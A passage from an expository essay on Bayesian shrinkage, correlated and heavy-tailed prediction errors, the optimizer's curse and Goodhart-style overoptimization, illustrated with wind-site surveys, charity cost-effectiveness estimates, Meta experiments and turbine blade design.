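Taking sixteen readings instead of one removes most of the error. Even unlimited readings would only reduce the error variance from 5 to 4. If the true values have a variance of 16, the cooperative should never move its estimate more than 16 / (16 + 4), or 80 per cent, of the way from the prior mean to the average reading.

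We can estimate σ from the scatter of the readings, but not τ, because a shared bias moves all the readings together and leaves their scatter unchanged. A firm that calculates its margin of error from the scatter of sixty-four readings will report a standard error of 0.5, but its typical error will be about 2.1. To estimate τ, we need to know how much the average error of this firm, or of similar firms, has varied between past projects. Subtracting an average bias doesn't reduce τ, because τ measures how far the bias in this case may differ from that average.

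### Predictors that share their errors

Hiring a second firm helps more than taking extra readings from the first if the two firms' biases are independent. If each firm's bias has a variance of 4 and each reading's random error has a variance of 16, averaging eight readings from each of two firms leaves an error variance of 4/2 + 16/16 = 3. Unlimited readings from one firm would leave 4.

But predictors often learn from the same data and make the same mistakes. Two survey firms may both rely on the same regional weather record, for example, and the record may come from a windy decade. If N predictors each have error variance ω² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average has an error variance of

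ω² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If the errors of ten predictors each have variance ω² and the correlation between any two is ρ = 0.5, the average of the ten has an error variance of 0.55ω², about the same as averaging 1.8 independent predictors. Averaging more of these correlated predictors can never do better than averaging two independent ones.

When only some predictors share data, a simple average gives the shared data too much weight. Suppose firms A and B use the same weather record, so their errors have a correlation of 0.8, while firm C puts up its own mast. All three have the same error variance ω². A and B both predict 640 and C predicts 550, so the simple average is 610. The average of A and B has an error variance of 0.9ω², hardly better than C's ω² alone. Weighting in inverse proportion to these variances gives C 47 per cent of the weight and A and B about 26 per cent each, and the combined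 prediction is 597. The two firms that agree no longer carry the site past 600. (The cooperative should still shrink the result towards the county average.)

Karnofsky uses the same reasoning when he puts more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. Estimating the correlation is the hard part in practice. Asking where each predictor got its data helps, but two firms with separate data may still share a method or an assumption.

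### When a higher reading is worse news

So far we have assumed that σ is known. Now suppose the cooperative inherits a file of old surveys. Half were careful, with a noise standard deviation of 1, and half were hasty, with a standard deviation of 3, but the file doesn't record which were which. V has mean 0, and we measure everything in standard deviations of V, so its variance is 1.

If we knew that a survey was careful, we would expect V to be M/2, and if we knew it was hasty, M/10. If we don't know which it was, we have to average the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, which depend on M. Careful readings have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.4, and hasty ones √10, or 3.2. A reading of 4 would be nearly three standard deviations from the mean for a careful survey but ordinary for a hasty one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a survey was careful are √5 × exp(−M²/5) to 1.

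| Reading M | Chance that the survey was careful | Expected V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.62 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.60 |
| 8 | under 0.01% | 0.80 |

Expected V peaks at about 0.64 when M is 2.6. It then falls until M reaches about 4.5, because each increase in M over that range is stronger evidence of a hasty survey than of a good site. Beyond that, we are nearly sure the survey was hasty, and expected V rises again by a tenth of each increase in M.

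The later rise occurs because no survey in this example can be worse than hasty. If the noise level can instead take any positive value and follows a log-normal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve), most surveys are moderately noisy and a few are terrible. In one version, with most noise levels between 1 and 3, expected V peaks at about 0.57 for a reading of 2.8 and declines for higher readings. No reading can therefore raise a site's expected V to 0.67, a level that a quarter of all sites exceed.

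Checking the source is therefore most useful when a reading is surprising. At M = 4, learning that the survey was careful raises expected V from 0.53 to 2, and learning that it was hasty lowers it to 0.4. At M = 1, the same findings move expected V from 0.36 to only 0.5 and 0.1, respectively.

### Which tail is heavier

The reversal is an instance of an older result in statistics. When a prior and a prediction conflict, normal distributions give an estimate between the two. If V has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a reading of 10 comes with normal noise of standard deviation 1, expected V is 5. But a V of 5 or more occurs about once in 3.5 million cases, and if V were 5, the reading would also have to be 5 too high. Hayashi (2020), in *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-$t$ Linear Regression Model*, points out that neither the prior nor the reading suggests such a compromise.

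Suppose instead that the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has far more extreme values. A large error alone then explains an extreme reading much better than a large error combined with an exceptional V, so the more extreme the reading, the less weight we should give it. With a Cauchy scale of 1, expected V is about 0.2 for the same reading of 10 and about 0.02 for a reading of 100.

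*Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013) summarizes how this result developed. In 1961, Bruno de Finetti described how Bayesian reasoning could naturally lead to rejecting extreme observations. In 1973, Dawid gave conditions on the error and prior distributions under which the expected value returns to its prior value, and O'Hagan generalized them in 1979. Andrade and O'Hagan (2011) note that light-tailed errors, such as normal ones, do not allow such rejection.

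According to *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2026), the critical condition is how quickly the tails of the two distributions decline relative to each other.

| Extreme true values | Extreme errors | What to believe after a very high reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rare (normal) | Rare (normal) | A compromise between the prior and the reading |
| Rare (normal) | Common (heavy tail) | Roughly the prior |
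| Common (heavy tail) | Rare (normal) | Roughly the reading |
| Common (heavy tail) | Common (heavy tail) | Either an ordinary V or one near the reading, with little in between |

In the last case the expected value can mislead, because it may fall between two clusters of plausible values. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review fifty years of proofs about such conflicts in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, but caution that the results don't yet cover models as complex as those statisticians routinely use.

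If the error is normal and we know its variance, a higher reading M never lowers expected V, whatever the distribution of true values. For example, when σ = 80, raising M by 64 multiplies the odds of a true value of 600 against 500 by exp(100 × 64 / 6,400), or about 2.7, however high M already is. Raising M favours the higher of any two possible true values in the same way, so expected V cannot fall.

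Cunningham's article uses Tweedie's formula, which expresses the same situation in terms of f(M), the density of predictions over all cases:

E[V | M] = M + σ² × d log f(M)/dM

Someone with thousands of predictions can estimate f directly and shrink each prediction without knowing how the true values are distributed. The expected value of V given M has slope Var(V | M)/σ², which is never negative. Cunningham lists as one possible case of the formula that the expected V falls as M rises, but this cannot happen under the formula's assumption that errors are normal with known variance. It can happen only if the noise level is uncertain, as in the file of old surveys, or if the errors aren't normal.

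We rarely know the whole error distribution. In Cunningham's example, an online experiment that shows an effect of 2 per cent, give or take 1, is persuasive, but an effect of 50 per cent with the same margin suggests that the experiment was set up wrongly. The stated margin covers only sampling noise, which is roughly normally distributed, while errors from mistakes in running the experiment have a much heavier tail.

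### Taking cost-effectiveness estimates literally

Karnofsky's post started a debate about how much this matters for giving to charity. He objected to donors who multiplied several rough guesses to estimate the good each charity did per dollar, then gave to the charity with the highest estimate. He argued that such donors would let a child drown to save a $1,000 suit if a wild guess suggested that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. They would also give charities a reason to publish high estimates and hide the details.

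His alternative was the shrinkage formula, with either a normal prior and normal errors or log-normal versions of both. To show its effect, he applied it to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginably large number of people otherwise. If the harm is large enough, even a tiny probability that the threat is genuine seems to justify paying. Karnofsky gives the value of one's actions a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mugger's claim implies a value of X, and he assumes that the error in this estimate also has a standard deviation of X. The expected value is then

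X / (X² + 1)

which is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.001 when X is 1,000. A cruder adjustment, which gives the claim a 99.99 per cent chance of being worthless, leaves an expected value of 0.0001X. That looks cautious, but it is 100 when X is a million.

The result depends on Karnofsky's assumption that the error grows with the claim. If the error had a fixed standard deviation of 10, the expected value would be X/101, and a mugger could raise it without limit by naming a larger number. The assumption seems reasonable for a mugger, who can easily name any number, but it is less obviously right for a careful study that finds a large effect.

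His choice of prior is more disputable. In the comments on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need shrinking, just as we should expect someone who scores 150 on an IQ test to score lower on a second one. But he denied that the right prior for Pascal's mugging is normal or log-normal. The choice matters because a normal prior makes enormous effects practically impossible before we see any evidence. If the probability that a claim of size X is true instead falls more slowly than 1/X, the expected value of paying still rises with X.

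A related reply is that some charities may really be hundreds of times better than others. If true values have a heavy tail and the errors are normal, high readings need little discount. Suppose the density of V falls as 1/V⁴ at high values and σ is 1. By Tweedie's formula, a reading of 10 needs a discount of only about 4/10, which leaves about 9.6. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 would give 5.

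This reply works for a large randomized trial, where the error is close to normal as long as nobody made a serious mistake in running it. It works much less well for the estimates Karnofsky was criticizing. When someone multiplies several guesses, each guess can be wrong by some factor, so the errors in the product have a heavy tail too. If the logarithms of the true values and of the errors are both normal with equal variance, the shrinkage formula halves the logarithm of the estimate. A charity that appears to be 100 times as good as the typical one is then probably about 10 times as good, and one that appears 10,000 times as good is probably about 100 times as good.

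Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much depends on the spread of the prior. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved for charities that treat a parasitic disease, and assumed it described the best 5 per cent of such charities. A typical charity would then save a life for about $260 if the middle 95 per cent of charities span a factor of ten in cost-effectiveness, and for about $4,500 if they span a factor of ten thousand. Barry thought this explained much of the disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, the group Ord belonged to.

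A wide prior can therefore count for or against a high estimate. If we know how the typical charity performs, a wider spread makes an outstanding estimate more believable. But if we know only that the estimate describes the best few charities, a wider spread means that a charity picked from the whole group will probably fall further short of it.

Karnofsky acknowledged that he couldn't usefully state his own prior for charities. He preferred to rely on intuition drawn from many kinds of experience, while admitting that this can become an excuse for believing what one likes. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post, commented that maximizing expected value may be the right goal even though explicit calculations of it usually mislead. This goes beyond the formula, which shows that a rough estimate deserves less weight than a precise one with the same midpoint, but doesn't show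 that intuition sets the weights better. To show that, we would need a record of how intuition and explicit calculation had each performed.

### Deferring to an expert

Some predictors output a probability, which the decision-maker has to turn into a degree of belief. Philosophers have asked what it means to defer to an expert when doing this. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) groups several proposals, including one by Gaifman from 1988, under the name Reflection. Under Reflection, you should adopt whatever opinions the expert turns out to have, so your probability for a claim q, given that the expert's probability for q is t, should be t.

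Reflection therefore rules out deferring to an expert you know is biased. A listener who knows The Weather Channel's record, for example, should read its same-day forecast of 20 per cent as 5.5 per cent. The listener can still apply Reflection to the recalibrated forecast.

Reflection also fails for some experts with no known bias. Dorst and colleagues call an expert modest if she isn't certain that her opinions are the ones to defer to. Once you suppose that she is the expert, you know something she doesn't, so you can't simply copy her opinions. Under a revised principle, New Reflection, you adopt the opinions she would have if she learned that she is the expert.

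But New Reflection is too weak. In one of the paper's examples, there are two possibilities, and in either one the expert gives an 80 per cent probability to the wrong one. You start at 50–50. If the expert learned that she was the expert, she could work out which possibility was true, so New Reflection is satisfied. Yet anyone who let her bet on their behalf would lose every time. (Someone who knew the pattern could reverse her answers, as with the mislabelled crack detector.)

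Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to let her make any decision for you rather than relying on your own opinions. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust, which says that for any quantity X and any threshold t, if you learn only that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t. The condition has to cover quantities as well as probabilities. In one example, you satisfy the version for probabilities, but the expert would always accept a bet that pays 29, −3 or −13 depending on which of three possibilities is true, and you expect to lose 0.26 on it.

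You can defer in this sense on some questions and not on others. The paper mentions a forecaster you trust about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. On a single question, you can also trust someone whose probabilities you wouldn't adopt. *local trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an adviser you should let decide even though she is overconfident when she is 75 per cent sure.

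Suppose a blade inspector gives a probability of 10, 75 or 95 per cent that a blade is cracked, each equally often, and the blades turn out to be cracked in 10, 70 and 95 per cent of cases respectively. Her 75 is too high, but 82.5 per cent of the blades she rates at 75 or above are cracked. Whatever threshold you pick, the share cracked is at least that high among blades she rates at or above it, and no higher than that among blades she rates below it. So if you must choose in advance between her judgment and a fixed guess of your own, you should let her decide.

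If only 90 per cent of the blades she rates at 95 were cracked, she would pay 93 pence for a ticket worth £1 if such a blade is cracked, and lose 3 pence on average. Total Trust fails because her highest probabilities are too high. An inspector whose probabilities were too close to the middle would pass, for example one who gave 70 per cent to blades that are cracked 90 per cent of the time and 30 per cent to those cracked 10 per cent of the time. The survey firm's predictions have no bias, but they fail because the sites it predicts at 700 average 572. They pass once the cooperative has shrunk them.

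Total Trust compares letting the expert decide with relying on what you believed before you consulted her. Someone who hears the first inspector's 75 per cent and has her record can instead believe 70 per cent and decide on that basis. If the record is accurate, this does at least as well on average as letting her decide.

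## Choosing among options by their predicted value

The cooperative can afford one turbine and has predictions for forty sites. If it builds on the site with the highest prediction, it should expect less electricity than the firm predicted, even if every prediction is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and argued that decision analysts didn't understand it well. They measured it by the expected disappointment, the average of M − V for the chosen option over many decisions.

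### Why the chosen option disappoints

The proof takes one line. Call the option with the highest prediction c, for chosen, and the option with the highest true value b, for best. Then

M_c − V_c ≥ M_b − V_c ≥ M_b − V_b

The first inequality holds because no prediction is higher than M_c, and the second because no true value is higher than V_b. Which option is best doesn't depend on the predictions, so the error M_b − V_b averages zero. The error in the chosen option's prediction is never smaller than that, so it averages zero or more. It averages exactly zero only if the best option is certain to get the highest prediction. The errors must be unbiased, but they don't have to be normal, independent or equally large.

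Smith and Winkler consider three options that are all worth exactly zero, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1 in each prediction. The highest of the three predictions averages 0.85, which is also the expected disappointment because the chosen option is worth zero. The expected disappointment grows more and more slowly as options are added, from 0.56 for two options to 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

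The winner's curse, an older effect, has much the same mathematics but involves several people estimating the value of the same thing. In Arbital's example, an item at auction is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus or minus an error of about $2. With ten bidders, the highest bid averages about $13. A bidder can avoid the curse by bidding less than his estimate, and he should lower his bid further when he has more rivals. Similarly, a builder who wins a contract with the lowest tender has probably underestimated his costs.

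The disappointment is smaller when the predictions for all the options share the same errors. Smith and Winkler describe two equally good options whose predictions are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one prediction is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the decision-maker then picks an option whose value was overestimated. If the errors are always the same, the chosen option's prediction is too high only half the time and is right on average. Plans for developing one oil field, for instance, may share errors because they all rely on the same estimate of how much oil it holds.

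The disappointment also shrinks when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler considered three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with noise of standard deviation 1. The figures they first printed were wrong, and they replaced them in a 2007 correction.

| Δ | Expected disappointment, first printed | Expected disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
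| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The wrong figures are still in circulation. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces the original page without the correction.

Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to an error in their simulation. It seems to have subtracted the value of the best option from the highest prediction, instead of the value of the chosen option. When Δ is 1, the highest prediction averages about 1.22. Subtracting the best option's value of 1 gives the 0.22 they first printed. But the chosen option is the best one only 73 per cent of the time and is worth about 0.68 on average, so the disappointment is 1.22 − 0.68 = 0.54. The same arithmetic reproduces both figures for Δ = 2.

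### How much to discount the winner, and whether to choose another

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) calls the gap between the winner's prediction and its true value the selective winner's curse, here 0.54. The gap between the winner's prediction and the value of the best option is the global winner's curse, here 0.22. The difference between them, 0.32, is the regret, what the decision-maker loses by not choosing the best option.

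Regret is the only part of the disappointment that comes from making a worse choice. The rest comes from expecting too much, so a decision-maker can be badly disappointed even when there was no better way to choose. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, makes this point about a series of small decisions. Suppose a developer picks between two turbine models at each of twenty sites, the models are equally good, and each prediction has independent noise of 80 megawatt-hours. Picking the higher prediction does no harm at any site. But if the developer adds up the twenty winning predictions, the sum will overestimate the yearly total by about 900 megawatt-hours, which is more than a typical turbine in the county produces in a year.

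If all the options have equal noise and nothing else distinguishes them in advance, the highest prediction is still the best choice. Shrinkage pulls every prediction towards the same average by the same fraction, so their order doesn't change. The county's sites average 500 with a standard deviation of 60, and the survey noise has a standard deviation of 80, so the highest of forty predictions will average about 716. Multiplying its excess over 500 by the factor of 0.36 found earlier gives an expected output of 578, which is still the highest of the forty.

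The discount can still change whether to build at all. The best site looks sure to produce the 600 a year that the cooperative needs when its prediction is 716, but looks unlikely to once the prediction is discounted to 578.

### Options with unequal noise

When some predictions are noisier than others, the option with the highest prediction may be a bad choice. Yudkowsky's example on Arbital has ten options, all with unbiased estimates. Five are worth 10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100.

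The highest estimate among the good options will be about 12. Each of the five bad options has a 37 per cent chance of an estimate above that, so at least one of them will exceed it about 90 per cent of the time. Choosing the option with the highest estimate therefore yields about −17 on average, although the winning estimate averages about 99. Picking one of the ten options at random would yield −5 on average.

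Adding options makes this worse. With just one option of each kind, choosing the higher estimate yields about −1.5, because the bad option has the higher estimate only 38 per cent of the time. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse*, another forum post, reports the same pattern in a simulation where some areas were noisier than others. Past some point, searching harder did worse than picking at random.

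Choosing the option with the highest estimate can favour options with noisy estimates, even when they are no better on average. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among thirty programmes. The true effects all came from one distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Fifteen "grounded" programmes had estimates with a standard error of 50, and fifteen "speculative" ones had a standard error of 200. An evaluator who picked the highest estimate chose a speculative programme 93 per cent of the time. Choosing only among the grounded programmes saved nearly twice as many lives.

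We can check that last figure by hand. The highest of fifteen grounded estimates averages 194 lives, of which 80 per cent, or 155, is real. The highest of fifteen speculative estimates averages 388, of which 20 per cent, or 78, is real. The speculative programmes were as good as the grounded ones, but their estimates were much less useful for finding the good ones.

### A bias shared by a class of options

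So far every prediction has been unbiased. Now suppose that twenty of the forty sites are in valleys and twenty on hilltops, and that the firm's predictions are 100 too high for every hilltop. If hilltops and valleys are equally good on average, a hilltop will have the highest prediction about 91 per cent of the time. The cooperative will then usually pick the most promising of the twenty hilltops, so the bias loses it only about 6 megawatt-hours a year, but its forecast for the site it picks will be far too high.

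The loss is larger if the favoured class is also worse. Suppose hilltops really produce 60 less than valleys on average. The highest prediction still belongs to a hilltop about 71 per cent of the time. The winning prediction averages 740, but the chosen site produces an average of 534. If the cooperative had ignored the hilltops, it would have got 567.

More surveys by the same firm won't help, because the firm would predict 40 more for the typical hilltop than for the typical valley even without noise. Shrinking all forty predictions by the same factor won't help either. The cooperative has to subtract 100 from the hilltop predictions and shrink each site's prediction towards the average for its class, which brings the expected output back to about 567.

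To do that, somebody must know that the class has a bias. Readers of titotal's article disagreed about one possible case. One argued that weaker studies, which observe people without assigning treatments at random, tend to overestimate effects, so charities relying on them would share an upward bias. Another cited a 2024 Cochrane review of health research, which found little such tendency in well-conducted observational studies. A third had compared methods using trials of development programmes and reported that the best observational method had an average bias of −0.025 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. This last result does not cover the bias that arises when journals prefer to publish large effects, so the studies that reach a charity evaluator can still be biased as a class.

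### Shrinking before ranking

Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each prediction according to its own noise before ranking the options. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves two claims about this method. For each option, let m be the expected true value given all the predictions. If we choose the option with the highest m, its true value will by definition average m, so the expected disappointment is zero. Any other rule picks an option with the same m or a lower one, so no other rule does better on average.

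In Yudkowsky's example, the ten options have an average value of −5 and a standard deviation of 15. The shrinkage factor is 0.98 for the precise estimates and 0.02 for the noisy ones. A noisy option would need an estimate of about 770, nearly eight standard deviations of error above its true value, to overtake the best precise one. The decision-maker therefore gets a value of 10 almost every time. In titotal's simulation, the factors are 0.8 and 0.2. The evaluator who applied them chose a grounded programme 90 per cent of the time and saved more lives than with any other rule tried.

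Developers of language models can use the same correction. *SAGE* (2026), a method for automatically improving a model's written instructions, shrinks the measured gain from each change it adopts. The noise in those measurements was larger than the spread of true gains, so the correction removed more than half of the amount by which a measured gain exceeded the average.

The shrinkage formula doesn't include the number of options. A longer list produces a higher winning prediction, which the same factor then reduces by a larger amount. The formula works if the cooperative considers forty different sites and chooses by the shrunken predictions, but it fails if the firm surveys one site forty times and reports only the highest reading, because the noise in that reading differs from the noise in an ordinary survey.

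### Fresh data and second predictors

A decision-maker who distrusts every prior can measure the winner again. The error in a new survey of the chosen site didn't affect the choice, so the new reading averages 578, the site's expected output. The cooperative shouldn't average the two readings, because the result would be 647 on average and keep half the exaggeration. It also shouldn't re-survey the top five sites and quote the highest new reading, because picking the highest would again favor sites with overestimates.

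Without new data, one can choose the winner using half of the existing data and estimate its value using the other half. This makes the estimate unbiased but the choice less reliable. Suppose an engineer tests two blade designs on 50 turbines each, and the designs' true average performance differs by a fifth of the standard deviation between turbines. By Berman and colleagues' formula, the engineer has a 16 per cent chance of picking the worse design with all the data and a 24 per cent chance with half of it.

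Berman and colleagues compared such methods in simulations, and none was best for every purpose. When the options were equal or nearly so, the least biased estimate of the winner came from cross-fitting, which splits the data in two, swaps the roles of the halves and averages the results. When one option was better by at least 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected estimate did best. Using all the data was always best for choosing an option. They also warn that removing bias usually adds variance. A manager deciding whether to replace a well-tested product may get an unbiased estimate too imprecise to show whether the new version is better.

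A second predictor can replace fresh data. The cooperative chooses using one firm's predictions and sets its budget using the other's. If the two firms' errors are independent and the second firm's predictions are unbiased, the budget is right on average. Hado van Hasselt applied this idea to Q-learning, a way of training a program by trial and error. Ordinary Q-learning uses the same estimates to pick the best next action and to value it, which makes the values too high. His Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, using one to pick the action and the other to value it.

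A second firm's estimate is a weaker check if its errors are not independent of the first firm's. If the two firms' errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the second firm's figure for the winning site will be about 69 too high, half the error in the first firm's figure. A shared bias is worse, because if both firms overestimate hilltop sites, the second firm's figure will seem to confirm the choice of a hilltop.

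### A test on experiments at Meta

Technology companies constantly face the optimizer's curse because they test thousands of changes on random samples of users and launch the ones that seem to work. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) tested a correction at Meta. They used 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples, so they could compare each original estimate with a later result.

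They compared three estimates. The first was the raw result. The second used ordinary shrinkage, with the spread of true effects (s²) estimated from past experiments. The third, their own method, adapts the shrinkage to each experiment by replacing s² with

(M² + s²) / 4

so that a larger measured effect implies a wider prior. The table shows what this does when s² and the noise variance are both 1.

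| Measured effect | After ordinary shrinkage | After hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.14 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.62 |

The average gap between the estimate and the repeat experiment, in thousandths, was 1.280 for the raw results, 1.121 with ordinary shrinkage (12 per cent lower) and 1.012 with the hybrid method (21 per cent lower). Both methods probably improved the estimates of the true effects by more than this, because part of the gap came from noise in the repeat experiments, which no correction could remove. According to Mudd and colleagues, ordinary shrinkage discounted the largest successes too much.

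The method's developers reported these results, which come from one company. The hybrid method also assumes that extreme true effects are more common than extreme errors, so it barely changes a huge result. It would also barely change a huge result caused by a mistake in setting up the experiment, so Meta still needs to check for such mistakes before applying the correction.

### When the prior or the variances are wrong

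Shrinkage guarantees zero disappointment only if the prior and the noise levels are right. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that the adjusted figures are also estimates, so they may have the same problem. Abram Demski had claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart, but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019).

Arbital warns that a search will find mistakes in the prior or the variances. We can use its own ten options to show that selection favours those whose noise we have understated. Suppose the decision-maker shrinks all ten estimates, but has recorded the noise of one bad option as 2 when it is 100. That option's estimate barely shrinks, so the option wins 37 per cent of the time, and the average result falls from 10 to about −1. Recording a good option's noise as 100 instead would hardly change the result, because four other good options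 remain.

A mistake in the prior can be less harmful. If the cooperative thinks the county's sites have a standard deviation of 120 when it is 60, it will shrink too little and expect 650 from a site that averages 578. If the estimates for all sites are equally noisy, it still chooses the right site. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that people usually err in this direction, since those who know little tend to adopt a wide prior.

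Past decisions can supply both the noise variance and the variance of the true values. Repeated surveys of the same sites give the noise variance, here 6,400. The forty predictions have a variance of about 10,000, so subtracting the noise leaves roughly 3,600 for the true values. With forty sites, the estimated shrinkage factor could easily fall anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5 instead of 0.36, and with five sites the calculation would be nearly worthless. A company with thousands of past experiments can estimate the factor much more precisely. It can also compare the shrunk predictions for its past winners with their actual results. If the results are still lower on average, it is shrinking too little.

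Mudd and colleagues tested wrong priors in simulations. When the true effects had a much heavier tail than the prior allowed, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction, while the hybrid method always did better than no correction. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in an earlier, shorter paper with the same title, noted that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to the prior under selection. The objection is therefore right that a wrong prior can make estimates worse, but a prior estimated from a long record, with some allowance for error in the prior, can still improve on the raw figures.

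The reply is weaker when the best-looking options are unlike any recorded case. *AISC team report*, by a group that studied Demski's objection, points out that the highest-scoring actions usually lie far from the cases where anyone has measured the true value. The shrinkage factor for those actions must therefore be extrapolated.

Ben-Haim also asks where the probability distributions come from, and proposes a rule that doesn't need them. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable value, then chooses the option with the largest margin for error, which is the predicted value minus the minimum, divided by the prediction's usual error. Suppose a precise option is predicted at 12 with a usual error of 2, and a noisy one at 100 with a usual error of 100. If the minimum is 0, their margins are 6 and 1, so the rule chooses the precise option. If the minimum is 11.9, the margins are 0.05 and 0.88,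 so it chooses the noisy one. The rule still needs the size of the usual error, so understating the noise would distort its rankings too.

Charity evaluators get the least feedback on their predictions, because they almost never observe how many lives a programme saved. According to titotal, this is partly why GiveWell makes no explicit adjustment for the optimizer's curse. However, GiveWell does multiply the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13, because most of the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. A further correction for the curse would partly count the same doubt twice. But titotal suspects that judging each programme separately still favours the more uncertain ones.

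GiveWell also has a fund limited to programmes backed by many randomized trials, which avoids most of the problem without anyone having to estimate a prior. In titotal's simulation, the equivalent rule saved nearly twice as many lives as following the highest estimate. This result depends on the true effects of speculative programmes having the same spread as those of grounded ones. If the speculative programmes' true effects were also four times as widely spread, both kinds of estimate should be multiplied by the same factor of 0.8, and the best-looking speculative programme would save about four times as many lives as the best-looking grounded one.

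## Searching hard for a high score from a learned model

The cooperative chose from a fixed list of forty sites, but a manufacturer that designs turbine blades by computer can generate another thousand designs overnight and score them all with a learned model (a predictor fitted to past examples). When the cooperative's predictions were unbiased and equally noisy, a longer list made the winning prediction more exaggerated, but the winning site still got better. Searching for a high score from a learned model can keep raising the score while the chosen design gets worse, which is called overoptimization.

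### A model that is right about 99 designs in 100

Suppose the model scores 99 per cent of possible designs exactly right, and their true values V follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1 per cent have very thin tips, which crack early. Their V averages −3, with the same standard deviation, but the model was trained on blades with thick tips and scores every thin-tipped design 10 too high. The manufacturer generates n designs at random and builds the one with the highest score.

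| Designs generated, n | Average top score | Average V of the chosen design | Average V if thin tips did no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 5.5 | −0.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

Thin-tipped designs score about 7, which a sound design almost never reaches, so one of them gets the top score whenever the batch contains any. A batch of ten has a 90 per cent chance of containing none, and its best sound design is then worth 1.5 on average. For a batch of a hundred, that chance is only 37 per cent. Expected V peaks at 1.1 when n is about 11 and falls to its minimum of about −2 when n is about 350. It then recovers slowly, because a larger batch has more thin-tipped designs to choose from, but the manufacturer would need about three million designs to bring it back to 1.1.

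In the last column, thin-tipped designs are overrated but as good as any others. Expected V falls less, from 1.5 at n = 25 to 0.8 at about n = 230, and then keeps rising. By that point the manufacturer is choosing only among overrated designs. That wastes 99 per cent of the candidates, but the model still ranks the rest correctly.

An ordinary accuracy test gives little warning of the harmful version. The average error over all designs is only 0.1, and a test on a hundred random designs has a 37 per cent chance of including no thin tips, in which case the model looks perfect.

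### When selection stops helping or does harm

The two versions differ in whether the error depends on V. If the error is independent of V, selecting by score can't do worse on average than picking at random. For any given error, a higher V means a higher score, so a better option is at least as likely to pass a threshold as a worse one. That is why the last column never falls below 0.

The result's advantage over a random choice depends on the tails of the distributions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses several combinations of true values and independent errors. The table shows two of them, both with V equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the first, the errors are exponential with an average of 0.1, so large errors become rarer by a constant factor with each equal increase in size. In the second, the errors follow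 a power law, and the chance of an error exceeding x is (0.1/x)^2.5.

| Score threshold | Average V above it, exponential errors | Average V above it, power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

With exponential errors, raising the threshold from 2 to 10 cuts every option's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mix of options that pass stays the same. With power-law errors, the best option needs an error of 9 to pass a threshold of 10, and the worst needs an error of 10, which is nearly as common. The best option is then only 1.3 times as likely to pass as the worst, so the average of the options that pass returns almost to 0.5, where it started.

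The exponential case is the borderline. If the errors have lighter tails, as normal errors do, expected V keeps rising towards its maximum. If the errors have heavy tails and V doesn't, expected V falls back to the average of unselected options. When both have heavy tails, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. Expected V eventually declines if the errors have the heavier tail, but the decline may begin only under very strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, where the errors were small but had the heavier tail, it began only when selection kept about one option in four million.

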